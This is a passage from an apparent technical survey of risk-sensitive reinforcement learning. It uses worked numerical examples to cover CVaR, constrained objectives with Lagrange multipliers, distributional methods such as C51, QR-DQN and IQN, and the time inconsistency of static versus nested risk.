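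Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some such condition is needed. At γ = 0.1, the first step at which two runs differ outweighs all later steps. A reward function that assigns 0, 1 and 3 to three state–action pairs therefore ranks all runs exactly as one that assigns them 0, 2 and 3, although neither return is a rescaled copy of the other. Practitioners nearly always set γ at 0.9 or higher, so the open question has little practical importance.

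The theorem concerns the ranking of every run, but a designer might care only about the best policy. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can make any fixed rule from states to actions optimal by rewarding the agent for following it. But the designer must then know the right rule in advance. Training also rarely finds the exact optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

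The theorem also covers all conceivable runs, including those the environment makes impossible. In an environment that branches like a tree, each state has only one possible past, so the designer can adjust the final reward to produce any utility. The two-route problem is such a tree, which is why a crash penalty solved it. Skalse and Abate object that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would produce different behaviour in another environment.

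### What a record of past reward makes possible

If the difficulty is that the agent cannot see what it has already earned, the natural fix is to include that sum in the state. Bowling and colleagues give a simple case where this is needed. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With a heavy penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose whichever value the agent did not receive first, so that the total is always 1. The agent can follow this policy only if it knows the first reward.

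Ávila Pires and colleagues prove what the remedy achieves. Without discounting, and in runs of limited length, the designer can pay the agent f(new total) − f(old total) at each step, for essentially any utility function f. In the square-root example, this pays 3 for the first delivery and 1 for the later one, as it should. With discounting, f must also satisfy

f(γc) = κf(c) + (1 − κ)f(0) for every c,

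where κ, a number between 0 and 1, becomes the discount factor of the new problem. In endless runs, the steepness of f must have a limit as well. The exponential fails the test. The function min(c, 0), which counts only shortfalls below zero, passes it with κ = γ.

Exponential utility without discounting needs no such record. If u(G) = 1 − exp(−βG), then a run that begins with reward r and continues with return G′ has utility

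u(r + G′) = (1 − exp(−βr)) + exp(−βr) · u(G′).

The first term acts as a reward and the factor exp(−βr) as a discount, and both depend only on the current step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows more generally that rational Markovian preferences may require such a multiplier in addition to a reward. Skalse and Abate exclude this multiplier by holding the discount constant. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary between 0 and 1, which covers exponential utility as long as no reward is negative. At β = 0.01, however, a crash with a reward of −90 needs a multiplier of about 2.46, which is above the limit of 1.

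Ávila Pires and colleagues report a 2024 result by Marthe and others that dynamic programming without a record of past reward can optimise only linear and exponential utilities in undiscounted runs of limited length. Exponential utilities are still harder than usual to learn from samples. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) traces the problem to a logarithm in the Bellman equation, which biases estimates because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

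Keeping a record of past reward also creates a practical problem. Designers often use the reward only in training, where a simulator can supply it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) emphasises that an agent whose state includes past reward needs the reward after deployment as well. If nobody measures it then, the agent has to use a learned model of the reward, and errors in that model make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

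### CVaR and the independence axiom

The discussion so far concerns expected utilities. CVaR is not an expected utility because it violates the independence axiom. Ávila Pires and colleagues show the violation with returns of −1, 0 and 2, but the example of the two routes also shows it. They also prove that no reward can reproduce an objective that is not an expected utility, even when the state includes past reward.

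At α = 0.5, the short route scores 6 and the detour 7. Now suppose there is an even chance that the customer cancels before the vehicle leaves and pays a fee of 20. The choice of route matters only if the order stands. The worst half of outcomes is now all the trips that go ahead, so the short route scores its mean, 8, while the detour still scores 7. The agent therefore chooses the short route, even though it is more dangerous. If the customer then confirms the order and the agent recalculates, it will switch back to the detour.

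Economists were slow to accept the independence axiom, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways people's choices depart from expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave is separate from the goals they could rationally state. The example gives safety engineers their own reason to take the axiom seriously, because good news about fees should not make extra danger on the road acceptable.

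A second defense of expected reward uses the threshold form of CVaR. Once the threshold z is fixed, finding the best policy is an ordinary expected-utility problem in which only shortfalls below z count. Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt a theorem by Bäuerle and Ott which states that solving this problem at the best z yields a policy with the best CVaR. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) makes a similar connection for limits on CVaR and interprets the resulting utility as loss aversion in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. On this account, an agent that optimizes CVaR is maximizing an expected utility that depends on a reference point.

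The reference point changes with the environment, though. Without the fee, the best threshold is 7, and only a crash returns less than that. With the fee, all thresholds from 10 to 20 are equally good, and the detour returns less than any of them whenever the trip goes ahead. The same α therefore corresponds to different utilities in different environments, and finding the right utility requires knowing what returns the environment allows.

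If the designer knows the environment, some reward on an enlarged state will lead to a policy with the best CVaR, but no reward written beforehand will do so in every environment. Whether that counts against rewards or against CVaR depends on how much one trusts the independence axiom. No other way of specifying objectives is obviously better. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

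### Constraints and the price of harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm out of the reward altogether. Besides the reward, each step produces a cost, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises J_R(π), the expected return, subject to

J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost. The designer states how much harm is tolerable instead of how much reward would compensate for it. Legislators and insurers often find the first question easier to answer.

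The usual solution method turns the limit back into a price. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as finding

min over μ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J_R(π) − μ(J_C(π) − d) }.

The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier (most papers write it as λ). If a policy exceeds the budget, raising μ makes its score as low as one likes, so only policies within the budget can hold their value. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates:

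1. With μ fixed, improve the policy for the combined reward, which is the original reward minus μ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost. Raise μ in proportion to any excess over the budget, or lower it if there is room to spare, but never below zero.

Suppose the budget on the two routes is d = 0.01 crashes per trip, and each update changes μ by 1,000 times the excess. At μ = 0 the agent takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 0.01, so μ rises to 10. It keeps rising in steps of 10 until it passes 50. The short route then scores lower than the detour, so the agent switches, its crash rate drops to zero, and μ falls. From then on, μ hovers around 50. At μ = 50 a crash counts as −90 − 50 = −140, the same tipping point as before, but here the algorithm found it from the budget.

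At the tipping point, the two routes tie. The policy that uses the full budget takes each route half the time, with a mean of 7.5 and a crash probability of 0.01. No single reward can make this mixture better than both routes, because the mixture's mean always lies between theirs. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that one Markovian reward cannot reproduce the ranking that a constraint gives, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that no policy exceeds. An operator might have trouble explaining the half-and-half mixture, because it decides at random each morning whether to expose pedestrians to the dangerous road.

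Bowling and colleagues point out that constraints can violate independence, as CVaR can. The detour ranks above the short route because the short route exceeds the budget. But if each is replaced with an even chance of that route or the detour, both options are within the budget, and the one containing the short route ranks higher because it has the higher mean. They also show that constraints can break continuity.

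Nangue Tasse and colleagues also object that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that agents trained with one often exceed their limits in practice. They compared their learned penalty with two constrained algorithms on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. The constrained agents often broke the safety constraint even with the cost limit set to zero, while the agents with the learned penalty completed the task more safely. This is good evidence about the algorithms, but it does not show which objective is better, because a perfect optimiser of the constrained problem would stay within any limit that some policy can meet.

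*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) adds the CVaR of a separate safety cost to the objective with a fixed weight. In its simulations, a small wheeled robot reached its goal more often and collided less than with risk-neutral methods. Fixing the weight avoids a multiplier that rises and falls during training, but the designer must again choose the weight, and nothing enforces a limit on the final risk.

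### Three limits on the same cost

A limit on expected cost, like the goal of maximizing expected reward, can allow rare but severe outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the short path has the lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears and pushes the cost far above the threshold. The long path has a fixed cost within the threshold. An agent with a limit on expected cost takes the short path.

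Two other limits look at the distribution of the total cost C. A chance constraint limits the probability that C exceeds some amount. A CVaR constraint limits the average of the worst outcomes, which for costs are the highest ones. For costs, the threshold form becomes a minimum, as in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021):

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + (1/α) E[max(0, C − z)] }.

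A policy meets the limit as soon as any single z brings the expression down to the limit or below. (The meaning of α needs checking from formula to formula: McCarthy and colleagues use it for the size of the tail in one place and for everything outside the tail in another.)

Suppose an operator measures the damage its vehicles do to other people in a year. It considers three limits: expected damage of at most 10, a probability of at most 0.05 that damage exceeds 10, and a CVaR of at most 10 at α = 0.05. Four policies fare as follows:

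| Damage in a year | Expected damage | Probability above 10 | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 100 with probability 0.06, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.06 | 100 |
| 300 with probability 0.03, otherwise 0 | 9 | 0.03 | 180 |
| 1,000 with probability 0.03, otherwise 0 | 30 | 0.03 | 600 |

The policy that does damage of 100 has the lowest expected damage of the four but fails the other two limits. Tripling the damage and halving its probability satisfies the chance constraint but worsens the CVaR. The last policy also satisfies the chance constraint, which allows damage of any size at a probability of 0.03, but fails the limit on expected damage. Only the steady policy meets all three limits.

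The CVaR limit is the strictest here, as it always is when the amounts and α are the same. CVaR is never below the mean, and if the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is at most 10, then no more than 5 per cent of outcomes can exceed 10. However, the CVaR limit may leave few policies to choose from, or none. McCarthy and colleagues describe an algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, that uses the Lagrangian method but replaces the expected cost with the CVaR of cost. In their maze, the agent became so cautious in training that it took neither path.

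A limit on expected cost, the simplest constraint, can be enough for an all-or-nothing harm. If a run ends at the first crash and a crash has a cost of 1, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a crash, so limiting it to 0.01 is a chance constraint that allows at most a 1% probability of a crash. If a run can contain several crashes, the expected number of crashes is at least as large as the probability of having any, so limiting the expected number also limits that probability.

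### Small risks over many steps

Designers sometimes limit the risk of each step instead, because an agent can check a single action before taking it. Such limits can be far weaker than they look. If every step has a 0.1 chance of harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in 25 steps is

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93.

To keep the chance over the whole run at 0.05, the limit per step would have to be about 0.002. That limit works only for runs of this length. Over 1,000 steps, a chance of 0.002 per step compounds to about 0.86.

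The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If one hidden fault, such as a bad brake, causes all the harm, then the steps are dangerous in the same runs and the total chance of harm can be as low as 0.1. Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of harm in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Limiting the chance to 0.002 at each of 25 steps therefore always keeps the total within a budget of 0.05.

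However, giving each step an equal share of the risk budget can rule out acceptable trips. Suppose the only way to the customer crosses one junction with a crash probability of 0.03, and the rest of the trip is harmless. The trip is within the total budget of 0.05, but the limit of 0.002 per step forbids it. A budget for the whole run lets the agent take risks where it gains most, provided that it keeps track of how much of the budget it has used.

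Discounting can make even a cost budget for the whole run ineffective. McCarthy and colleagues, like many others, define the total cost with a discount factor, so later harm counts for less. At γ = 0.95, a crash after 100 steps adds only 0.95^100, or about 0.006, to the total. A policy that is certain to crash then would satisfy a discounted budget of 0.05. If the limit is meant to keep the probability of harm low, the cost needs to be undiscounted, even if the reward is discounted.

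## Learning the distribution of returns

Calculating CVaR and checking most limits on harm require the probabilities of bad returns, which the mean does not provide. Estimating these probabilities by recording the total rewards from thousands of complete runs from every state is rarely practical, because a vehicle may meet a given combination of road, weather and traffic only once. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead learns from single steps, using the Bellman equation to relate the mean return of each state to that of the next. Distributional reinforcement learning also learns from single steps, but it relates the full distributions of returns.

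### One update by hand

Write G(s, a) for the random return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. The distributional Bellman equation is

G(s, a) =ᴰ R + γG(S′, A′),

where S′ and A′ are the random next state and action, and =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose a vehicle starts at a depot and then drives along a mountain road. The agent's stored distribution for the road is that of the short route: 10 with probability 0.98 and −90 with probability 0.02. Leaving the depot uses fuel, so R = −1, and γ = 0.9. With probability 0.1 the customer cancels at that moment, and the run ends with no further reward. The agent updates the depot's distribution in three steps:

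1. Discount the returns from the road, so that 10 becomes 9 and −90 becomes −81.
2. Add the reward of −1. The possible returns are now 8 and −82, or −1 if the customer cancels.
3. Weight each return by the probability of reaching it. This gives 8 with probability 0.882, −82 with probability 0.018 and −1 with probability 0.1.

The mean is 5.48, the same value the ordinary equation gives (−1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 8), but only the distribution shows the rare loss of 82.

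A learning agent usually doesn't know these probabilities. It observes one transition at a time, and after each one from the depot, it moves the depot's distribution slightly towards the next state's distribution, with its returns discounted and the reward added. That target is also an estimate, so early errors could in principle compound.

### Which errors shrink

For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues proved that the errors shrink if one measures them by the Wasserstein distance. Its simplest form is

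W₁(G, H) = the integral of |VaR_u(G) − VaR_u(H)| over u from 0 to 1.

This is the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions at the same level u. Other versions give larger gaps more weight, and the extreme version, W∞, is the largest gap. Applying one update to two sets of return distributions multiplies the largest distance between them, across all states and actions, by at most γ. The update is therefore a contraction, and repeating it leads to the policy's true return distributions from any starting point.

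Suppose the stored distribution for the road wrongly gives a return of 10 with certainty. Its distance from the true distribution is 0.02 × 100 = 2. After the update, the error at the depot is 0.018 × 90 = 1.62, which is within the limit of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The update is not a contraction in total variation distance, because that distance compares only probabilities, and discounting brings outcomes closer together without changing their probabilities. If an estimate leaves out a 2 per cent chance of a crash, that chance will still be missing after any amount of discounting.

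The error in the tail can be large even when the Wasserstein distance is small. CVaR averages only the quantiles below α, so an error of W₁ in the distribution can change CVaR by as much as W₁/α. In the example, the error of 2 raises the road's CVaR at α = 0.1 from −10 to 10, an increase equal to the maximum of 2/0.1 = 20.

The guarantee also requires the policy to stay fixed. An agent normally improves its policy as it learns, by assuming in each update that it will next take the action with the highest estimated mean return. The means still converge quickly, but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which one state always leads to a second, where the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble. If the gamble returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, its mean is 0.01, so it is the better choice on average. But if the estimates of both outcomes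 are 0.02 too low, its estimated mean is −0.01, and the update gives the first state a certain return of 0. The distance from the correct distribution then rises from 0.02 to 1. If the two actions have exactly the same mean, some tie-breaking rules make the distribution alternate for ever.

This instability does almost no harm to an agent that maximizes only the mean return, because the two actions have nearly equal means. But it could do a lot of harm to a risk-averse agent, since one action is riskless and the other has a 50% chance of losing nearly 1.

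### C51: fixed outcomes, learned probabilities

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution for every state, so each method fixes part of the description and learns the rest. C51, the 2017 algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns. It places 51 values, or atoms, at equal intervals of 0.4 from −10 to 10, and a neural network outputs a probability for each atom under each action. To learn from a recorded transition, the algorithm does the following:

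1. It computes the mean return of each action in the next state and picks the action with the highest mean.
2. It discounts that action's atoms and adds the observed reward, moving any value outside the range to the nearest end.
3. It splits the probability of each moved atom between the two nearest fixed atoms, giving more to the closer one. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the atom at 2.4 moves to 3.16, so nine-tenths of its probability goes to 3.2 and one-tenth to 2.8.
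4. It adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to this target, using the cross-entropy loss that is standard in classification.

The last step departs from the Wasserstein theory because an algorithm that has access only to sampled transitions cannot in general minimise the Wasserstein distance directly. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) narrowed the gap between the theory and the algorithm by connecting the method to the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and by proving that a sample-based version converges.

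The CVaR of C51's output is the probability-weighted average of the lowest atoms, up to a total probability of exactly α. A cautious agent computes this for every action and takes the action with the highest CVaR.

The fixed range can make that result badly wrong. On the short route, C51 with its original limits would record a crash as −10 instead of −90. At α = 0.2, the true CVaR is 0, but the agent would calculate it as 8 and prefer the short route to the detour, which has a CVaR of 7. Bellemare and colleagues treated all returns beyond the limits as equivalent, which worked well in games. A designer worried about rare disasters needs to know before training starts how bad they can be.

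### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned outcomes

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an algorithm that fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, instead of fixing the returns and learning their probabilities. For each action, it outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. The i-th output estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of the i-th of N equal probability intervals. The outputs can take any value, so the designer doesn't have to specify a range.

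The method learns the quantiles with the quantile-regression loss. For an estimate θ of the quantile at level u and an observed target y, the loss is

u(y − θ) if y ≥ θ, and (1 − u)(θ − y) if y < θ.

At u = 0.1, each target above the estimate raises it by 0.1 times the step size, and each target below lowers it by 0.9 times the step size. These changes cancel on average when one target in ten lies below the estimate, which makes the estimate the 0.1-quantile.

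To form its targets, QR-DQN takes the N estimated quantiles for the next action with the highest mean return, discounts them and adds the reward. It then compares every target with every current estimate. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the update followed by the quantile approximation is a contraction in W∞. They also tested the method in a small grid world with random moves, where the learned distribution approached one built from 1,000 simulated runs. They got their best results on Atari games by replacing the loss's sharp corner with a smooth curve, although the outputs are then no longer exact quantiles.

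CVaR is the average of the lowest αN outputs. On the short route with N = 200, four of the levels lie below 0.02, so a perfectly trained network would output −90 four times and 10 for the rest. The lowest 20 outputs average −10, the correct CVaR at α = 0.1. With N = 10, the lowest level is 0.05, so even a perfectly trained network would output 10 at every level, and the learned distribution would not include the crash.

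### IQN: the quantile level as an input

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes the third design, the implicit quantile network (IQN). The network takes the level u as an input instead of using a fixed grid of levels, and it outputs the estimated u-quantile of the return for each action. It converts u into a list of features and multiplies them by the features it extracts from the game screen. During training, the algorithm draws random levels for both the estimates and the targets and applies the same quantile loss.

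A risk-neutral agent draws quantile levels uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages the outputs. To estimate CVaR, the agent draws them between 0 and α instead. Other ways of drawing the levels produce other risk measures, including ones that favour good outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues apply the same method to costs, but draw levels from the top of the range because high costs are the bad outcomes.

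Random draws add noise to the estimate. The published agent used 32 draws per decision. On the short route at α = 0.1, an average of one fifth of the draws would fall in the crash region, so the estimate would have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of about 7. Evenly spaced levels would remove most of this noise.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tried several risk measures on six Atari games. Cautious agents did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the agent that used CVaR at α = 0.1 did somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one on three of the six games. The experiment measured average scores, so it doesn't show whether the cautious agents avoided bad outcomes. One suggested explanation for their gains is that cautious players survive longer, which earns more points in many games.

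### Why risk-neutral agents improve too

All three methods build on DQN, an agent that learns only the mean return of each action. In the 2018 comparison by Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, the median score over 57 Atari games, as a percentage of a human player's, was 79 for DQN, 178 for C51, 193 for QR-DQN and 218 for IQN. (The mean score was less reliable. Bellemare and colleagues had to correct C51's from 1,010 to 701 per cent because of one game, Atlantis.) These scores are dated, but the improvement over DQN is still puzzling, because every agent in the comparison chose its actions by their mean return.

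If the agent could store every state separately and update it exactly, learning distributions would make no difference to such choices: the mean of the updated distribution is the same as the updated mean. The benefit must therefore come from approximation, as Bellemare and colleagues argue. They suggest several causes:

- Predicting many features of the return may teach the network more about the game than predicting one number.
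- Averaging many changing distributions may dampen the swings that occur when the preferred action keeps switching.
- The cross-entropy loss is comparatively easy to minimise.

They also show a moment in Space Invaders when some actions will lose the game. The learned distributions represent losing and surviving as separate outcomes, while an average would combine them into a score that never occurs.

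The practical gains are well established, but their cause is less certain. Later evidence counts against some simple versions of these explanations. If the benefit came only from making many predictions at once, IQN should have scored about the same as DQN when it used a single pair of quantile levels per update, but its long-term score was still about three times DQN's. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concludes that an easier loss cannot fully explain C51's success either. It also proves a weaker performance guarantee for its distributional algorithm than for one that learns only the mean. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most of the experimental support came from deep neural networks, and it was unclear whether simpler problems would benefit.

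### A balloon controller and a search for algorithms

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no sideways propulsion and steered by changing altitude to find favourable winds. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports a 39-day test over the Pacific with nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of their target more often than Loon's hand-designed system and used less power. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the learned controller kept balloons within that range about 55 per cent of the time on average.

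The controller was a QR-DQN agent with 51 quantiles, trained for more than a month in Loon's simulator, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Standard QR-DQN chooses actions by their mean return, and Candido mentions no special weight for bad outcomes. He attributes safe flight to a separate safety layer around the network. The balloon is good evidence that distributional learning can work outside games, but it is not an example of using the distribution to be cautious. The test compared a learned controller with a hand-designed one, so it also does not show how much the distribution contributed.

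AlphaTensor used the shape of the return distribution to seek risk rather than avoid it. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for efficient algorithms into a single-player game. Each step corresponded to one multiplication and earned a reward of −1, so a higher return meant a faster algorithm. The network learned quantiles of the return with the same loss as QR-DQN. When evaluating a position, the agent averaged only the quantiles above 75 per cent.

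Fawzi and colleagues averaged the highest quantiles because the game has no randomness of its own and they wanted the single best run. A hundred failed attempts use only computing time, while one success yields an algorithm that anyone can check and reuse. One algorithm found this way multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 in 47 steps, down from the previous best of 49. The same learning method can also produce a cautious agent if the designer averages the lowest quantiles instead.

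### Continuous actions

C51, QR-DQN and IQN score every action in a short list, such as the buttons of a game controller. This doesn't work for a robot arm that can apply any force within a range, because there are too many options to score. Actor-critic methods handle this with two networks. The actor proposes an action, the critic estimates its return, and the actor learns to propose actions with higher estimates. If the critic outputs quantiles, the actor can learn to raise the average of the lowest ones, which is CVaR.

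*DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2025) combined a learned distribution of returns with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. The resulting method, Distributional Soft Actor-Critic, can optimise either the mean or a measure of risk, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with on a range of continuous-control tasks. The bonus makes risk harder to interpret, because if the critic learns the distribution of reward plus bonus, its lower quantiles match those of the real return only when the bonus is small.

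More recent work uses the distribution in other ways. In healthcare, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises differences between the return distributions of clinically similar patients. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) combines a return distribution with a more flexible kind of policy, but still defines the best policy as the one with the highest mean return.

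### What the distribution describes

A learned return distribution gives the probabilities of different returns under one policy. Suppose the vehicle must decide whether to drive to a junction where it can take either the short route or the detour. If the distribution comes from a risk-neutral agent, it includes a 2 per cent chance of a crash, because that agent will take the short route. A cautious agent would take the detour and avoid that risk, so the CVaR of this distribution would greatly overstate the danger of driving to the junction. IQN avoids this problem by using the same risk measure when it updates the distribution and when it acts. Even then, choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step may not produce the policy with the best CVaR for the whole run.

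Chance here also includes whatever the agent cannot observe. In the Atari game Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal values that never appear on the screen. C51's predictions showed two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. Bellemare and colleagues also found smooth, spread-out distributions in otherwise deterministic games, and attributed the spread to the approximation.

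The learned distribution does not show how uncertain the agent's estimate of it is. If one operator has recorded one crash in 50 trips and another has recorded 1,000 crashes in 50,000 trips, both records give a crash probability of 0.02. An algorithm that fits both records perfectly will produce the same distribution and the same CVaR for each, although the estimate from 50 trips could easily be several times too high or too low.

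Fawzi and colleagues blur this distinction when they call AlphaTensor's distribution the agent's "belief" about the smallest number of multiplications that a problem requires. The network learns from the results of finished games and worked examples. If all of these had needed 49 multiplications for a given problem, the distribution would have concentrated on 49 and left almost no probability for a solution with 47.

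## Risk over many steps

An agent that maximises its mean return can plan one state at a time, because the best action in a state is the same whether the agent chooses it in advance or on arrival. Under CVaR, the best action can differ between the two, even when the agent knows every probability exactly. Hau and colleagues give an example in which a run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁ the agent chooses between action a₁, which returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and action a₂, which always returns 0. In s₂ it has no choice and the return is 10.

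### A plan that reverses on arrival

Before the run starts, the agent can plan to take either a₁ or a₂ if it reaches s₁. The probabilities of the possible returns are:

| Plan | −50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ in s₁ | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 25 |
| a₂ in s₁ | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 5 |

At α = 0.7, the two plans have these CVaRs:

a₁: (0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ −7.1

a₂: (0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ 2.9

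The agent therefore plans to take a₂. Now suppose the run does start in s₁, and the agent recalculates with the same α. Action a₂ still returns 0, but a₁ now has a CVaR of

(0.4 × (−50) + 0.3 × 100) / 0.7 ≈ 14.3,

so the agent switches to a₁. Researchers call such a reversal time inconsistency. In this problem it happens at every α between 0.6 and about 0.78.

Both calculations are correct, but they average over different runs. Under a₁, the worst 70 per cent of all runs include every run through s₂ but only the 40 per cent of runs through s₁ that lose 50. The calculation on arrival averages the worst 70 per cent of runs through s₁, including half of those that return 100. Moghimi and Ku (2026) similarly note in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* that optimising CVaR at α = 0.1 in a later state may not improve the worst tenth of returns from the start.

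The reversal matters for any machine that replans as it goes. An agent that recalculates in every state will take a₁, so its CVaR from the start is −7.1, although it could have achieved 2.9. One can defend the switch, because once the run has reached s₁, it can no longer earn the return of 10 in s₂. This defence uses the same reasoning as the independence axiom, and the earlier example of a customer who might cancel an order showed a similar reversal. But if a regulator has set α as a limit on the risk of whole runs, an agent that recalculates will break the limit even though each calculation appears to respect it.

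### Static and nested risk

There are two ways to apply a risk measure ρ to a run of many steps:

static: ρ(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

nested: ρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + γρ(R₃ + …)))

Static risk applies ρ once, to the return of the whole run. Nested risk, which many papers call dynamic risk, starts from the end. At each step it replaces everything that follows with a single risk-adjusted value, adds the current reward and applies ρ again. This gives a recursion much like the ordinary Bellman equation:

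V(s) = max over actions a of ρ(R + γV(S′) | s, a).

The plan and the decision on arrival then always agree, because both use the same V. According to *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), nested risk is consistent over time and has Bellman equations, while static risk is often easier to interpret and model.

In Hau and colleagues' problem at α = 0.7, nested CVaR gives s₁ a value of 14.3, from a₁, and s₂ a value of 10. Applying CVaR again at the start gives

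(0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14.3) / 0.7 ≈ 11.2.

The value 11.2 is hard to interpret. It averages the worst 70 per cent of values, one of which is itself an average over the worst 70 per cent of runs through s₁, and this is not the mean of the worst 70 per cent of all runs. A static CVaR of −7.1 simply means that, over many runs, the worst 70 per cent return −7.1 on average.

Nested risk can also become extremely cautious because, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), it compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. For example, each trip on the short route has a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.1. Over 50 independent trips, without discounting, the nested CVaR is therefore −500, which is the total after ten crashes. The chance of ten or more crashes is about one in 20 million. The static CVaR of the total is about 200.

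The nested score also depends on how the model divides time into steps. If the model treats the 50 trips as a single step, nested CVaR is 200 as well. Having a controller decide ten times a second instead of once a second can therefore make it more cautious, even if α stays the same.

Nested CVaR is often over-cautious, but not always. In the problem with s₁ and s₂, the gamble is optimal under nested CVaR at α = 0.7 but not under static CVaR. Its nested score of 11.2 is far above its static score of −7.1, so nested CVaR is not a lower bound on the static CVaR of the same policy. Entropic risk avoids this conflict when rewards are undiscounted, because its static and nested versions are then equal.

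### Greedy choice from a learned distribution

An apparent shortcut for a distributional agent such as IQN is to take the action in each state whose remaining return has the highest CVaR, and to learn on the assumption that it will do the same in the next state. Moghimi and Ku note that the simplicity of this approach has made it popular, including in offline learning, where the agent has only recorded data.

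*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) reports that Lim and Malik showed with counterexamples in 2022 that this greedy rule converges to neither the best static CVaR nor the best nested CVaR. Hau and colleagues' problem shows the failure for static CVaR. At α = 0.7, a greedy agent with perfect distributions takes a₁ in s₁ because 14.3 is greater than 0, and gets a static CVaR of −7.1 instead of 2.9.

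The greedy rule does not optimise nested risk. Suppose an agent at α = 0.1 must either make ten trips on the short route or accept a guaranteed loss of 50. The total return of the ten trips has a CVaR of about −17, so the greedy agent makes the trips. Their nested CVaR is −100, so an agent that optimises nested risk accepts the loss. The greedy rule considers the whole remaining return, as static risk does, but applies the risk measure afresh in every state. This makes it a third objective, which nobody has given a reason to use.

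Lim and Malik's remedy updates a threshold during the run and uses it to choose actions. They proved that the policy with the best CVaR is a fixed point of their new update, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) points out that they did not prove that learning reaches this policy. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* adds that the update's behaviour is generally unknown for policies that are not yet optimal. Another limitation, according to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), is that Lim and Malik focus on a special setting in which some policy that uses only the current state has the best CVaR.

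### A risk level that changes along the way

If 0.7 is the wrong risk level to use in s₁, perhaps the agent can work out the right one. Under a₁, the worst 70 per cent of all runs contain 40 per cent of the runs through s₁ and all the runs through s₂, so the right levels are 0.4 and 1. Pflug and Pichler turned this idea into an exact formula for a fixed policy. It uses the form of CVaR in which an adversary distorts the probabilities:

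CVaR_α(G) = min over q of Σ q_s · CVaR_{α_s}(G | s), where α_s = α · q_s / p_s.

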